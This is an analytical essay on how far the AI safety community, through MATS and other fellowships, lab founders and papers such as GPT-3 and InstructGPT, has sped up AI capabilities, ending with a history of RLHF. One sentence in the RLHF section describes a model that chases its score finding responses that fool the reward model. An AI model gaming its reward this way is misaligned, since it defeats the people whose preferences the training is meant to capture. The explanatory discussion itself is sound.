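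A larger problem is that the respondents were not a random sample. Someone who came through a safety programme and then took a job making models more powerful has an obvious reason to ignore the programme's survey. Busy people at safety organisations may ignore it too, so the bias could run in either direction, but the first group is the one that matters here. If one in ten non-respondents worked on capabilities, the share among all alumni would be about 6%.

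The survey also relied on respondents to classify their own jobs. MATS printed some of their job descriptions, including "Pretraining team at Anthropic". Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Few jobs are closer to the core of capabilities work. This may be the one person who chose the capabilities option. If not, this person classified a pretraining job as something else, and the true number of alumni working on capabilities is at least two. Someone who joined Anthropic for its safety mission might sincerely describe any job there as alignment work.

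Ryan Kidd, MATS's co-executive director, doubts that safety work can be cleanly separated from capabilities work. In a January 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, he said that "all safety work is capabilities work", because people are more willing to use a system that does what they want. If he is right, a survey with separate boxes for safety and capabilities measures people's intentions much better than the effects of their work.

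### Later figures from MATS

A later figure for the share in capabilities is much higher. A commenter on the Coefficient Giving post, who refers to "our alumni" and so presumably works at MATS, reported that the programme's longitudinal career data show eight alumni in safety roles for each one in capabilities. By that ratio, 11% of the alumni in those two groups work in capabilities, compared with about 2% in the survey. The commenter did not give the number of alumni, the dates or how roles were classified.

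The two figures are fairly easy to reconcile. For the ratio among all 157 alumni to be 8:1, about 14 of the 85 non-respondents would have to work in capabilities, assuming they entered safety work at the same rate as the respondents. That is one in six, which is plausible. Later cohorts may also have joined the labs more often. MATS had about 446 alumni by January 2026, so most of them finished after the period that the 72 responses describe. The 8:1 figure is probably the better estimate because it comes from tracking alumni over time, but nobody outside MATS can check it.

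Another MATS survey, from the third quarter of 2025, recorded each alum's type of employer but not whether the job was in safety or capabilities, so a pretraining engineer and an alignment researcher at the same lab would give the same answer. In a 2026 analysis, MATS used answers from 106 of the 123 alumni who responded and warned that the sample leans heavily towards engaged and successful people.

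Even the employer figures are hard to use. Added up across cohorts, they imply that 95% of respondents worked at an AI safety organisation and 81% at a frontier lab. Alumni at Anthropic might reasonably have put their employer in both categories, but 81% is far higher than any other evidence suggests. The commentary accompanying the table also puts the share at safety nonprofits and companies at only "50–80%+". There was probably an error in coding the answers.

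MATS acknowledges that its understanding of its own impact is "still more qualitative than it should be" in *Impact Analyst*, a job advertisement for someone to build a proper record of fellows' careers.

Alumni surveys don't cover the people MATS turned away. About 2,200 people applied for roughly 120 places in the summer 2026 cohort. Some of the other 2,000 or so will have learned machine learning partly in order to apply, and some of them will end up at frontier labs. Whether MATS should get the credit or the blame for them is debatable, but they are among the people the community draws into AI.

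### The LinkedIn study

Public profiles can cover people who do not answer surveys. For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay collected the LinkedIn profiles of 647 past participants in nine fellowships. The largest group, 218, came from MATS. The other fellowships included GovAI, which focuses on AI policy, and ERA, a research fellowship.

Clay estimated that about 80% of the people profiled were still working in AI safety. He used AI tools to extract the data, then judged each case by eye without a formal definition of safety work, and he asked readers to treat the result as a rough indication. Several readers were surprised that the figure was so high. It may be high partly because the profiles included current participants, who automatically count as working in AI safety until their fellowship ends.

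One reader asked how many fellows worked for the labs "creating the risks", and in which roles. Clay estimated 4.5%, or about 30 people, excluding anyone on an explicit safety team. That is about 17 people in safety for each person at a lab outside its safety teams, if the two groups do not overlap.

The 4.5% could overstate or understate the share doing capabilities work. It presumably includes lawyers, recruiters and policy staff, who do not make models more capable, and it leaves out researchers on safety teams whose work makes models more useful, as RLHF did. It also averages over very different programmes. Nearly 200 of the profiles came from GovAI, Talos and IAPS, which mostly prepare people for policy work and are unlikely to send many to a pretraining team. At the extreme, if all 30 had been through MATS, the share among MATS fellows would be 14%, close to what the 8:1 ratio implies.

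The study leaves out people who never listed their fellowship on LinkedIn. It is hard to know which way this biases the result. An engineer on a capabilities team may see no reason to mention a safety fellowship, though MATS is prestigious enough that many would.

Coefficient Giving's own surveys, from 2020 and 2023, have a more serious gap, because they would rarely have reached anyone who had dropped safety for ordinary capabilities work. The foundation chose people who were doing, or seemed likely to do, valuable work on catastrophic risks, including some employees at AI labs. It asked a few hundred of them what had shaped their careers. In the 2023 survey, 60% of respondents named, without prompting, at least one programme or organisation funded by the capacity-building team among their top four influences. University groups came first, at 25%. The surveys are decent evidence that the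 programmes change careers, but they provide almost no evidence of how often the programmes lead people into ordinary capabilities work.

### Safety staff and capabilities staff

Calculating a share of talent from these numbers requires a total. The most detailed count of safety staff is *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), which estimates about 600 full-time equivalents in technical safety research and 500 in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. The 2022 version estimated 300 and 100. The author listed the organisations, looked at each one's team page, staff on LinkedIn and research output, then made a self-described intuitive guess.

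One reader thought that Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, not the 30 in the table. Another noticed that the author's estimates for past years had risen with each revision, and suggested that the current figure might be too low by 50% to 100%. The list of 500 people in non-technical work also includes 50 at the European AI Office, which enforces a broad law on AI and deals with much besides catastrophe. Some of those 500 would not belong to the safety community under the motive rule.

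The count for the labs themselves is only 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. Olson (2026) reached a much higher number in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, a Bloomberg opinion column, but she also argued that it was low, writing that the people working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of the column, gives her total as roughly 373 full-time safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3.4% of the more than 11,000 people those companies employ. About 200 of the 373 were at OpenAI and two or three at xAI.

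Growth may explain some of the gap. Kidd said that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling each year, a rate that would turn 40 people into 120 in a year. Growth cannot easily explain the difference between 15 and 200 at OpenAI. The two counts most likely used different definitions. The 2025 analysis looked for teams working full-time on technical safety or on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Olson's column mentions errors and harm to users' mental health, so her definition of safety work probably extends well beyond catastrophic risk.

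There is no comparable count of capabilities staff. The 11,000 covers everyone at the four labs, including salespeople and accountants, so the 10,600 who remain after subtracting the safety staff are not all capabilities researchers. Totals for the wider field are even rougher. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* put machine learning at 100,000 people or more, and most of them have never worked on a frontier model.

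Even so, these totals are good enough to put an upper limit on the fellowships' contribution. If all 446 MATS alumni worked in either safety or capabilities, a ratio of 8:1 would put about 50 in capabilities. That is 0.5% of the four labs' staff, and some of the 50 will work elsewhere. Clay's 30 fellows come to 0.3%. Even if only a third of the labs' employees did research or engineering, 50 people would be 1.4% of that group.

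The training programmes supply a very small part of the labs' present workforce, but this is weak evidence about the community's total share of talent. The fellowships are recent, and counting their alumni leaves out people who joined DeepMind or OpenAI in the 2010s out of concern about AI, helped to start Anthropic, or read about AI risk online and applied directly to a lab. A headcount also gives a co-founder the same weight as each of the labs' roughly 11,000 staff, which is a poor measure of a co-founder's share of the talent.

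### From 10:1 to 7:1

The case for the programmes rests more on how few people work on safety than on how few graduates go to the labs. The commenter who cited the MATS survey illustrated this with invented numbers. In the example, there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and MATS trains 1,000 more people, half of whom go into each field. That makes 10,500 people on capabilities and 1,500 on safety, so the ratio improves from 10:1 to 7:1, even though half of the graduates went to what the commenter would regard as the wrong side. The commenter thought that a 50% loss to capabilities was very pessimistic.

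The arithmetic is correct, but the ratio can improve even as progress in capabilities speeds up. The safety field has grown by 50% and the capabilities field by 5%. If progress in capabilities were proportional to the number of people working on it, a system that would have taken ten years to build would now take about nine and a half. Safety researchers would do about 14,300 person-years of work in that time, 43% more than the 10,000 they would have done without the programme, but they would have nearly six months less to do it.

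This is a good trade for someone who thinks more research will solve alignment. It looks worse to someone who is counting on governments to pass laws or on the public to understand what is happening, because 500 extra alignment researchers do little to speed up legislation. The speed-up in AI progress may also be smaller than 5%. If computing power limits progress more than people do, another 500 researchers will mostly be waiting for access to the same chips.

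The invented example also leaves out the growth of both fields. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* found that technical safety staff had grown by about 21% a year, while a commenter there estimated that capabilities staff were growing by 30% to 40%. At that rate, a capabilities field of 10,000 would grow by 3,000 to 4,000 people in a year without the programme, so the programme's 500 amount to about two months of ordinary hiring. If capabilities grew at 35% a year and safety at 21%, the ratio of capabilities to safety staff would return from 7:1 to 10:1 in a little over three years.

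Because the labs were going to hire thousands of people regardless, the harm from the programme's capabilities graduates looks small. For the same reason, a single burst of training does not change the balance for long, and the programmes would have to keep expanding to hold it steady.

### How many capabilities researchers one safety researcher offsets

To weigh the two groups of graduates against each other, people at MATS have used a break-even ratio, the number of additional capabilities researchers whose harm one additional safety researcher would cancel out. If that number is *k*, a programme that sends *s* people into safety and *c* into capabilities does more good than harm when

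*k* × *s* > *c*

Kidd (2023), in *How MATS addresses "mass movement building" concerns*, put *k* at 5 to 10 for the median MATS scholar. He thought a cohort was very unlikely to produce one to five capabilities researchers, but that even such a cohort would do far more for alignment than against it. The commenter who reported the 8:1 figure has since raised the estimate to about 100, adding that 10 "isn't crazy".

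Neither number comes from a measurement. Kidd's reasons were that safety research still has more easy discoveries left to make, and that most capabilities researchers "do pointless stuff like image generation". The second reason is sensible for the median person in machine learning. It is much weaker for safety fellows who move into capabilities, because they are quite likely to join a frontier lab, and someone on Anthropic's pretraining team, for example, is not the median capabilities researcher.

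The sizes of the two fields suggest another way to arrive at *k*. Assume, as in the example above, that the goal is to get as much safety work as possible done before advanced AI arrives, and that each field's output is proportional to its staff. If there are *S* safety researchers and *C* capabilities researchers, the total amount of safety work is proportional to *S* ÷ *C*. New people raise that total when safety grows by a larger percentage than capabilities:

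*s* ÷ *S* > *c* ÷ *C*

This is the same as the first condition with *k* = *C* ÷ *S*. Under these assumptions, the break-even ratio equals the existing ratio of capabilities staff to safety staff, which depends on who is counted.

| Safety staff | Capabilities staff | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (invented) | 10,000 (invented) | 10 |
| 373 at four labs | About 10,600 other employees of those labs | 28 |
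| 1,100 in technical and non-technical work | 100,000 in machine learning | 91 |
| 600 in technical work | 100,000 in machine learning | 167 |

A *k* of 10 and a *k* of 100 could therefore both be right, depending on where one draws the boundaries of the two fields. The 100,000 is the least suitable total because it includes many people who have no effect on when advanced AI arrives, which makes each capabilities recruit look less harmful than they are. The 28 is also too high, because it includes the labs' office staff among the researchers.

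If *k* is 10 or more, the survey results hardly matter. In the worst case for the first MATS survey, if all 85 non-respondents had gone into capabilities, there would be 86 alumni in capabilities and 56 in safety. With *k* at 10, those 56 would offset 560 capabilities researchers, and MATS would still come out far ahead. With *k* at 100, a programme could send 99 of every 100 graduates to the labs' capabilities teams and still break even, so no plausible survey result could count against it.

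At the reported ratio of 8:1, MATS does more good than harm if *k* is above one eighth. This would hold even if a capabilities researcher did seven times as much harm as a safety researcher did good. That margin looks comfortable, but some people in the debate would put *k* below an eighth, or below zero.

One commenter under the Coefficient Giving post, for example, suspects that a good deal of alignment research only makes today's models reliable enough to deploy, without helping to control much more capable ones. Such research would speed up capabilities without reducing the eventual danger, so each new safety researcher would make things worse, and a survey showing that every MATS graduate had gone into alignment would be bad news. Another commenter thinks that most current alignment work is useless, as most work in any field is, but that the people doing it help in other ways, mainly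 by explaining to others what is at stake. On that view, *k* depends on how well the graduates communicate, which no career survey records.

A program's net effect also depends on what its participants would have done without it. Kidd argued that most MATS scholars were already graduate students in machine learning or related subjects and would have worked in AI anyway. If so, the alumni who work on capabilities would have been in the field without MATS, and some of those who work on safety would otherwise have worked on capabilities. MATS might even have reduced the number of capabilities researchers. Clay called the question of what fellows would otherwise have done the "Golden Egg" of his subject, but had no method for answering it.

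All of these ratios also describe the median recruit, who may not be the one who matters. A commenter on the Coefficient Giving post argued that, loosely speaking, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all came out of earlier efforts to get people interested in existential risk, and that if those count, capacity building has "probably been strongly net negative to date". Others replied that anyone who counts the labs must also count the wider movement to reduce the risk. If the labs are counted, a few founders would outweigh several hundred alumni, whatever the value of *k*.

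## Founders and research leaders from the safety community

Counting a co-founder as one employee among thousands is misleading if a few researchers do most of the important work. For example, one new employee can change a lab's whole research programme by persuading it to start building large language models.

### How unequal research output is

In 1926 the statistician Alfred Lotka counted the papers that chemists and physicists had published and found that the number of authors with *n* papers was roughly 1/*n*² of the number with one paper. For every 100 people who published one paper, about 25 published two and one published ten. Under that rule, if nobody writes more than 100 papers, the most prolific 1% of authors write about 19% of all papers and the top 10% write about 55%. Raising the limit to 1,000 papers roughly doubles the top 1%'s share.

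A commenter in a forum discussion about AI researchers guessed that ideas are less concentrated, with the top 1% of researchers having perhaps 10% of them. Paper counts are a poor measure of ideas. They can overstate concentration because senior scientists are often listed as authors on all of their group's work, and understate it because a single paper can matter more than a hundred others.

Early researchers may also contribute more than later ones. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. If AI follows the same pattern, headcounts understate the contribution of a group that arrived early. But AI may have more unexplored approaches left than chip-making, which would reduce the advantage of arriving early.

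Unequal output raises the safety community's share only if its members are over-represented among the most productive people. The relationship is

output share = *q* × *T* + (1 − *T*) × (*h* − 0.01*q*) ÷ 0.99

*h* is the community's share of all researchers, *q* is its share of the top 1%, and *T* is the top 1%'s share of total output. In an invented example, the community makes up 3% of researchers and 30% of the top 1%.

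| Output from the top 1% of researchers | Community's share of output |
|---|---|
| 1% (everyone equal) | 3% |
| 10% (the commenter's guess) | 5.5% |
| 19% (Lotka's rule, limit of 100 papers) | 7.9% |
| 38% (Lotka's rule, limit of 1,000 papers) | 13% |
| 82% | 25% |

Even if the safety community's share of the top 1% of researchers were ten times its share of all researchers, that 1% would have to produce 82% of the output for the community to supply a quarter of it. Publications are far less concentrated than that. But publication counts leave out starting a company, hiring its first researchers and deciding which model to train, and far fewer people do those things than write papers.

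*q* is also unlikely to be high for people with safety in their job titles. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* said that the seven people on OpenAI's scalable alignment team were not the company's "most legendary" researchers. If the community has an outsized share, it comes mainly from people who ran labs or research programmes.

### Five careers

Shane Legg, Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and Jan Leike all worried about advanced AI before most of their colleagues did, and all held senior positions at a frontier lab. The fullest account of what they did there is Richard Ngo's *What just happened?*, which is more reliable about events at labs where he was working at the time. Ngo worked on alignment at DeepMind and on governance at OpenAI, according to MATS's profile *Richard Ngo*. He joined DeepMind in 2018 and OpenAI in 2021, so he saw DeepMind's turn towards language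 models from inside, but he knows about the arguments over GPT-3 at OpenAI mostly from other people.

**Shane Legg** has the earliest record of concern, and gave talks on the dangers of AGI before he co-founded DeepMind. By the time Ngo arrived, Demis Hassabis held almost all the executive power and Legg seemed somewhat sidelined. Legg had recently set up a technical AGI safety team and a secretive AGI team, which some staff nicknamed the "danger team". The AGI team trained AI systems to control characters in simulated worlds. For a while it was building a huge game world called Gaia, where agents would relive parts of evolution, such as hunting and eating each other.

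Ngo doesn't think anything came of Gaia. The AGI team was mostly research engineers, because few research scientists wanted to work on AGI. Legg had a clear safety motive and ran a team that aimed directly at more capable AI, but today's systems came from a different approach. His main contribution was helping to found DeepMind.

**Dario Amodei** ran OpenAI's safety team and also led the scaling of its language models. Around 2018 he wrote a long, unreleased document arguing for what he called the "big blob of compute" hypothesis, which is, very roughly, that applying more computing power to existing methods would produce most of the remaining progress in AI. He later led the training of GPT-3 on 10,000 Nvidia V100 chips. GPT-1 had mainly been the project of Alec Radford and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI researchers who had no comparable record of safety work at the time.

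One of Amodei's motives is well documented, but he may have had others. In 2019 he told the journalist Karen Hao that he wanted a model strong enough for a "meaningful conversation about human values and preferences". Ngo understands that Amodei also wanted to extend OpenAI's lead over China. It is therefore hard for outsiders to tell whether Amodei's scaling work counts under the narrow reading of membership.

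**Paul Christiano** had been active on LessWrong since 2010 and was doing serious alignment research by 2013. At OpenAI he worked on RLHF and ended up managing the alignment team. In *AMA*, a question-and-answer session on LessWrong in spring 2021, he said he would probably have left sooner if Irving's departure had not put him in charge. He wanted to return to theory, but had stayed largely to establish a team that applied the best available alignment methods to the strongest models.

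Christiano's case is the hardest to judge because, as Ngo understands it, he opposed the strategy of scaling up language models to help alignment. Yet he worked at OpenAI, which did this, and co-wrote the paper on InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. When someone at the 2021 session asked him to imagine that his research had been bad for the world, he gave five possible explanations. The third was that he had provided "social cover for irresponsible projects". The fifth, and in his rough ordering the least plausible, was that his alignment work had significantly hastened the arrival of dangerous AI.

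*What just happened?* makes both charges. Ngo searched for public criticism of OpenAI from Christiano's time there and found only an endorsement of its safety team. He concedes that employees rarely criticise their employers in public. Christiano's presence may have led many people to trust OpenAI, but it's hard to tell how many.

**Geoffrey Irving** proposed debate, a safety method in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge find the truth. He supported scaling at OpenAI, and Sebastian Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine* quotes him on the team's early trouble getting models to obey instructions: "OK, let's just make the language models stronger." He then moved to DeepMind, knowing that OpenAI had already built models more than ten times the size of GPT-2.

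DeepMind's leaders had paid relatively little attention to GPT-1 and GPT-2. Hassabis believed that language had limited value without some grounding in the physical world. Irving reproduced a paper he had written at OpenAI, "Language Is Enough", which argued that the people who wrote the text were already grounded in the world. In 2020 he and Jack Rae started Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model, and he later led Sparrow, its early chatbot.

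Irving's career is the best evidence that a headcount can miss a large effect. He was only one researcher moving from OpenAI to DeepMind, yet he seems to have got DeepMind working on large language models sooner. How much sooner is less certain, because OpenAI published GPT-3 in 2020, and a paper that prominent would probably have got DeepMind's attention anyway.

**Jan Leike** worked on DeepMind's safety team, where he gave a talk in 2019 arguing that AGI might be about six years away. Ngo recalls that few others at DeepMind besides Legg were sympathetic to that view. Leike, Ngo and Miljan Martic also worked on training simulated characters to follow instructions in ordinary language. In 2021 Leike moved to OpenAI, where he took over the alignment team and helped lead its work on InstructGPT.

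More recently, Anthropic has pushed hard to automate alignment research. Ngo expects that Leike played a significant role in this, since Leike had advocated it for years, but that is a guess. Ngo also thinks that a model good at alignment research would be about equally good at capabilities research, which is plausible.

These five people favored different research directions. Amodei and Irving promoted larger language models, Christiano seems to have resisted them, and Legg's AGI team focused on simulated worlds. A single total for "the safety community" combines all of this work, including the work that led nowhere.

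### The authors of three papers

Another approach is to take important papers and count how many of their authors belonged to the community. The tally below is an illustration, not a published estimate. It covers the 2020 paper that introduced GPT-3, with 31 authors; the 2020 scaling laws paper, with 10, which showed how a language model's performance improves predictably with size, data and computing power; and the 2022 InstructGPT paper, with 20. The lists contain 48 different people, because all ten scaling laws authors are also listed on the GPT-3 paper and three people are listed on both the GPT-3 and InstructGPT papers.

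The tally uses three rules, each wider than the last:

- **Strict:** the person co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016. This covers Amodei, Christiano and John Schulman.
- **Middle:** the person passes the strict rule, or Ngo describes them as an alignment researcher or as motivated by alignment. This adds Leike, Jeff Wu and Jacob Hilton.
- **Wide:** the person passes either of those rules, or signed Anthropic's first research paper in 2021. This adds Amanda Askell, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Tom Henighan, Jared Kaplan, Ben Mann and Sam McCandlish.

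| Paper | Strict | Middle | Wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling laws (10 authors) | 10% | 20% | 60% |
| GPT-3 (31 authors) | 3% | 6% | 29% |
| InstructGPT (20 authors) | 10% | 25% | 30% |
| All three (48 people) | 6% | 13% | 27% |

The safety community's share of the credit for the scaling laws paper varies by a factor of six depending on the rule used to decide who counts as a member. Almost all of the difference comes from the people who later went to Anthropic. Given the company's declared purpose, their move is decent evidence of a safety motive, but it came after the papers they are credited for. Some of them may have become concerned about safety only later, or may have left mostly because they liked working with Amodei.

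The GPT-3 count also depends on whether later work makes someone part of the safety community. Sutskever co-authored the GPT-3 paper and in 2023 began co-leading OpenAI's team for aligning superhuman systems. Including him would raise the broad estimate of the community's share of the paper's authors from 29% to 32%.

The three rules also miss people. Daniel Ziegler, another GPT-3 author, did some of OpenAI's first work on applying human feedback to language models, and Ryan Lowe led OpenAI's alignment team with Leike, but neither meets any of the rules. The InstructGPT paper describes itself as a joint project of that team, so a rule that counted everyone on an alignment project would put the paper's figure at 100%, even though some of its authors worked on products.

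Giving each author equal credit is another judgement call. Amodei gets 1/31 of the credit for the GPT-3 paper, although he led the scale-up. If the first and last authors instead shared half the credit and the others divided the rest, the GPT-3 paper's strict figure would rise from 3% to 25% and its wide figure from 29% to 62%, because Brown was its first author and Amodei its last. InstructGPT's wide figure would fall from 30% to 17%, because its first and last authors, Long Ouyang and Lowe, fail all three rules.

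The choice of papers matters at least as much. All three came from OpenAI in the years when its safety-minded staff were most influential. The 2017 Google paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind almost all large language models, would score zero out of eight under every rule. Irving and Legg appear on none of the three author lists, so they get no credit.

The roster is most useful for checking claims that the community's part in OpenAI's breakthroughs was either trivial or overwhelming. Across the three papers together, roughly a tenth to a third of the people came from the safety community, and its share of the leadership was higher.

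### Whether founding a lab counts as capabilities work

At his 2021 session, Christiano gave a version of the argument for ignoring small contributions. He said that even if he worked full-time to push AI forward, he would be a small part of that effort, but he was a much larger fraction of the work people would miss if the field moved too fast. He added that the comparison fails if alignment work isn't helping. His comparison resembles the break-even ratio that people at MATS use to compare safety and capabilities recruits.

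One reply challenged the first half of the argument. It is probably the comment by Beth Barnes that people were still citing five years later. Barnes went on to found METR, which measures what AI systems can do. The writer reasoned that if the safety community is broadly right about AI, it is also right about some important things about how AI will develop that other machine learning researchers get wrong. A few people with correct beliefs could then contribute as much as a much larger fraction of the field. The writer still thought Christiano's overall point stood, but suggested that he sometimes overestimated how obvious things were to everyone else.

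The careers above give this argument some support. Amodei and Leike expected scaling to work when few of their colleagues did, and Irving brought the same conviction to DeepMind. But Legg's AGI team took AGI just as seriously and pursued it through simulated worlds. People outside the safety community also reached the scaling view independently. The computer scientist Richard Sutton argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods backed by more computing power work best in the long run.

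In July 2026 two LessWrong commenters returned to the subject, probably in response to Nikola Jurkovic, who had urged people to contact smart friends outside AI safety individually and encourage them to switch to it. He thinks the AI companies will more likely than not start a loop of AI systems improving AI systems within three years, which would leave little time for slower kinds of recruitment.

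The first commenter thought such recruits would now do little to speed up AI. The commenter argued that the safety community had done a fairly small fraction of all capabilities work but a considerably larger fraction of the work by people who took AGI seriously, which is how it came to help create the labs. In the commenter's view, Barnes's prediction that the safety researchers of 2021 would substantially accelerate AI had therefore "aged well". But AGI is now "in the water supply", with so many machine learning researchers taking it seriously that one more makes much less difference. The commenter didn't think this was clear-cut and asked for data or theoretical arguments against it.

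The second commenter objected that helping to create AGI labs should count as capabilities work, which would mean that the community did "a very significant fraction" of the total over the past decade. The commenter said that OpenAI and Anthropic alone account for a huge part of recent progress, and that safety researchers have been closely involved in both.

Both sides agree that the community helped to create the labs, but they disagree about how much of the credit for AI progress belongs to founding them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the community did 5% of the ordinary work and 60% of the founding. Its share of the total credit is then about 11% if founding deserves a tenth of that credit, and about 33% if founding deserves half.

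Credit for founding a lab also has to be split among all its founders. Legg was one of DeepMind's three founders, so the safety community's share of the credit there might be about a third. At Anthropic, its share is close to all of the credit. OpenAI is somewhere in between, depending on how one counts Elon Musk and Schulman and how much weight one gives Sam Altman's remark about Yudkowsky's arguments.

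The second commenter also rejected the claim that new recruits matter less now. The commenter argued that many researchers talk about AGI because it has become socially acceptable, and that they are much worse at working out what comes next. People who think for themselves about advanced AI lay out a conceptual roadmap and often build what is on it. The commenter's example was Anthropic, which caught up with DeepMind and OpenAI from far behind. Its staff, the commenter said, take superintelligence and self-improving AI more seriously than most researchers at those two companies. The commenter also thought that Barnes now underestimates how much METR speeds up AI, but gave no estimate.

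Anthropic's catch-up is hard to credit to its conviction about superintelligence alone, because it also had experienced staff from the start. Eight of the GPT-3 paper's 31 authors also co-wrote Anthropic's first paper, so the company began with many of the people who knew best how to train such a model. It may have been far behind in money and computing power, but it wasn't far behind in expertise.

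### Advice to work at the labs

Some people concerned about AI safety joined the labs because they were advised to. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit with roots in effective altruism, advises people on how to do good with their careers and runs a job board that has listed positions at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It described the board's listings as "handpicked to help you tackle the world's most pressing problems".

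Remmelt Ellen criticises those listings in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*. Ellen complained to 80,000 Hours that some of the jobs had little to do with safety. The organisation removed one, a software engineering role on a team that handled human data, because it looked more focused on capabilities than it had in the original advertisement. Ellen found that others with similar titles remained, including prompt engineer, IT support and product research engineer.

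Part of Ellen's complaint was that the button on the 80,000 Hours job board led straight to the employer's page, even though 80,000 Hours had published a long article telling people to take enormous care before joining an organisation that might be a huge force for harm. He suggested linking each listing to the article's section on limiting the downsides. He also asserted that more than half of the board's audience was not much aware of the potential problems, but gave no evidence for this.

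A staff member who signed himself Benjamin replied that 80,000 Hours disagreed with the basic claim. He said it listed the jobs mainly because working at a lab could be the best career step for some readers, "even in non-safety roles". The article he pointed to argued that a leading but careful AI project could be a force for good, and that a job at a top lab brings skills, reputation and contacts. It said that slower progress in capabilities would probably be better, all else equal, but that some kinds of progress might reduce risk, for example by keeping less cautious competitors out of the field.

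Ellen responded that staff at all three labs could use that last argument against each other. He also doubted the article's claim that delay might be dangerous because the supply of computing power would keep growing in the meantime. The labs were buying chips faster than Nvidia could make them, and he thought their demand was one reason the supply was growing.

Other readers defended the advice. One commenter argued that if a safety-minded person turns down a job at a lab, someone less skilled and less worried about safety will take it. The same commenter thought a capabilities job might even be better than a safety job, because capabilities staff see more of what a company is building and managers may find it harder to dismiss a worried engineer than a worried member of the safety team.

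This defence depends on how skilled the replacement would be. If the replacement would be less skilled, the safety-minded recruit speeds up the lab's work, which is the harm critics have in mind. If the replacement would be just as skilled, the recruit does no extra harm, but the case for going depends entirely on influence. Ellen said he knew of no researcher who had blown the whistle on their own lab. The commenter answered that there was nothing to blow the whistle on yet, since the systems of the time were not an existential danger.

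Ellen also thought it was a mistake to treat the choice as an individual one, because if 80,000 Hours and similar organisations stopped recommending the labs, a whole community would learn that something was wrong with them. Another reader worried about a "halo effect", in which a lab looks better because a group known for doing good recommends it. That better reputation might attract recruits who would never have consulted the job board, and a count of safety-minded staff wouldn't include them.

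*Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* credits the safety community with a large part in founding the labs. Its writer also doubted that outsiders can judge the labs' leaders, and felt only slightly better able to assess the character of Anthropic's leadership than that of FTX, whose founder had led Anthropic's Series B.

The dispute went on without figures for how many readers had taken the jobs. In response to Benjamin, Ellen asked how many applicants had read the article first. In *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, Samin claims that "dozens" of people work on capabilities at Anthropic because they think it is good for the world to have that company at the frontier, and that they would refuse the same work at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. He gives no count or source. If the number is around 50, it matches the rough estimate of MATS alumni doing capabilities work at all employers,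 and some people may be in both groups.

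## Safety researchers' part in human feedback training and scaling

The case that the safety community supplied ideas, as well as money and people, rests mostly on two techniques, RLHF and the scaling up of language models. Richard Ngo relies on both when he calls alignment researchers' role in AI progress "major". The history of RLHF is fairly easy to trace from one paper to the next. The history of scaling is harder to trace because several companies were building bigger models at the same time, and the central ideas came mostly from people with no record of worrying about AI risk.

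### How RLHF works

Pretraining produces a model that can continue almost any text but is often bad at answering questions. If asked for the capital of France, for example, it may continue with more quiz questions, because lists of them are common on the internet. RLHF is one way to fix this, and the standard example is OpenAI's method for training InstructGPT, published in early 2022.

OpenAI first had contractors write good responses to prompts, then trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. This is supervised learning, which means training on examples of the right output.

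Then the model wrote several responses to each of a new set of prompts, and the contractors ranked them. OpenAI used the rankings to train a separate reward model, which gives each response a score, *r*. The gap between two scores predicts which response a person would prefer:

probability that a person prefers A to B = e^r(A) ÷ (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

In 1952, the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a formula for ranking things from paired comparisons. Under this formula, if A scores 2 and B scores 1, people should prefer A about 73% of the time.

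The last step is the reinforcement learning. The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (PPO, in OpenAI's case) adjusts the language model to score higher. A model that chases the score too hard finds responses that fool the reward model and annoy people, so the training goal includes a penalty for drifting too far from the supervised model:

goal = *r* − β × log(*p*new ÷ *p*old)

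Here *p*new is the probability the model now gives the response, *p*old is the probability the supervised model gave it, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

The InstructGPT paper reported that the last step of RLHF took less than 2% of the computing power used to pretrain GPT-3. A lab that already has a large model and knows how to do RLHF can add it with little extra computing power.

### Learning from feedback before 2017

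Computer scientists outside the safety community were training machines on human judgement years before OpenAI existed. In 2008 Brad Knox and Peter Stone, at the University of Texas at Austin, built TAMER, in which a person watches a program play Tetris and signals approval or disapproval. By 2012 groups in France, Germany and Oregon were training programs on comparisons, made by people or simulated judges, between pairs of behaviours, which is the kind of feedback that RLHF uses.

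*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) usually gets the credit for modern RLHF. Paul Christiano and five colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind wrote it, and they acknowledged that they followed the same basic approach as Riad Akrour and colleagues in France. Akrour's group had worked on small problems with hand-chosen features. Christiano's group made the approach work with deep neural networks, on Atari games and simulated robots. In the best-known example, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do a backflip without anyone writing a formula for a good one. It learned from about 900 comparisons, which took one person less than an hour.

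The safety motive for this paper is well documented. Christiano, Jan Leike, Shane Legg and Dario Amodei were among the six authors, and the introduction linked the difficulty of specifying goals to worries about AI systems whose objectives don't match ours. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), Christiano dated his interest to a post he wrote in 2015. He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI was to have people evaluate its actions and train it to take the ones they rated highly. Most machine learning researchers he talked to, and many alignment researchers, thought this would need far too much human time. He considered simulating the feedback with an algorithm to show that a practical amount would be enough, but Amodei, his manager, persuaded him to use real people.

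Others invented learning from human feedback, but the safety community produced the version that the labs went on to use, at a time when most of the field thought the approach was impractical.

### From backflips to ChatGPT

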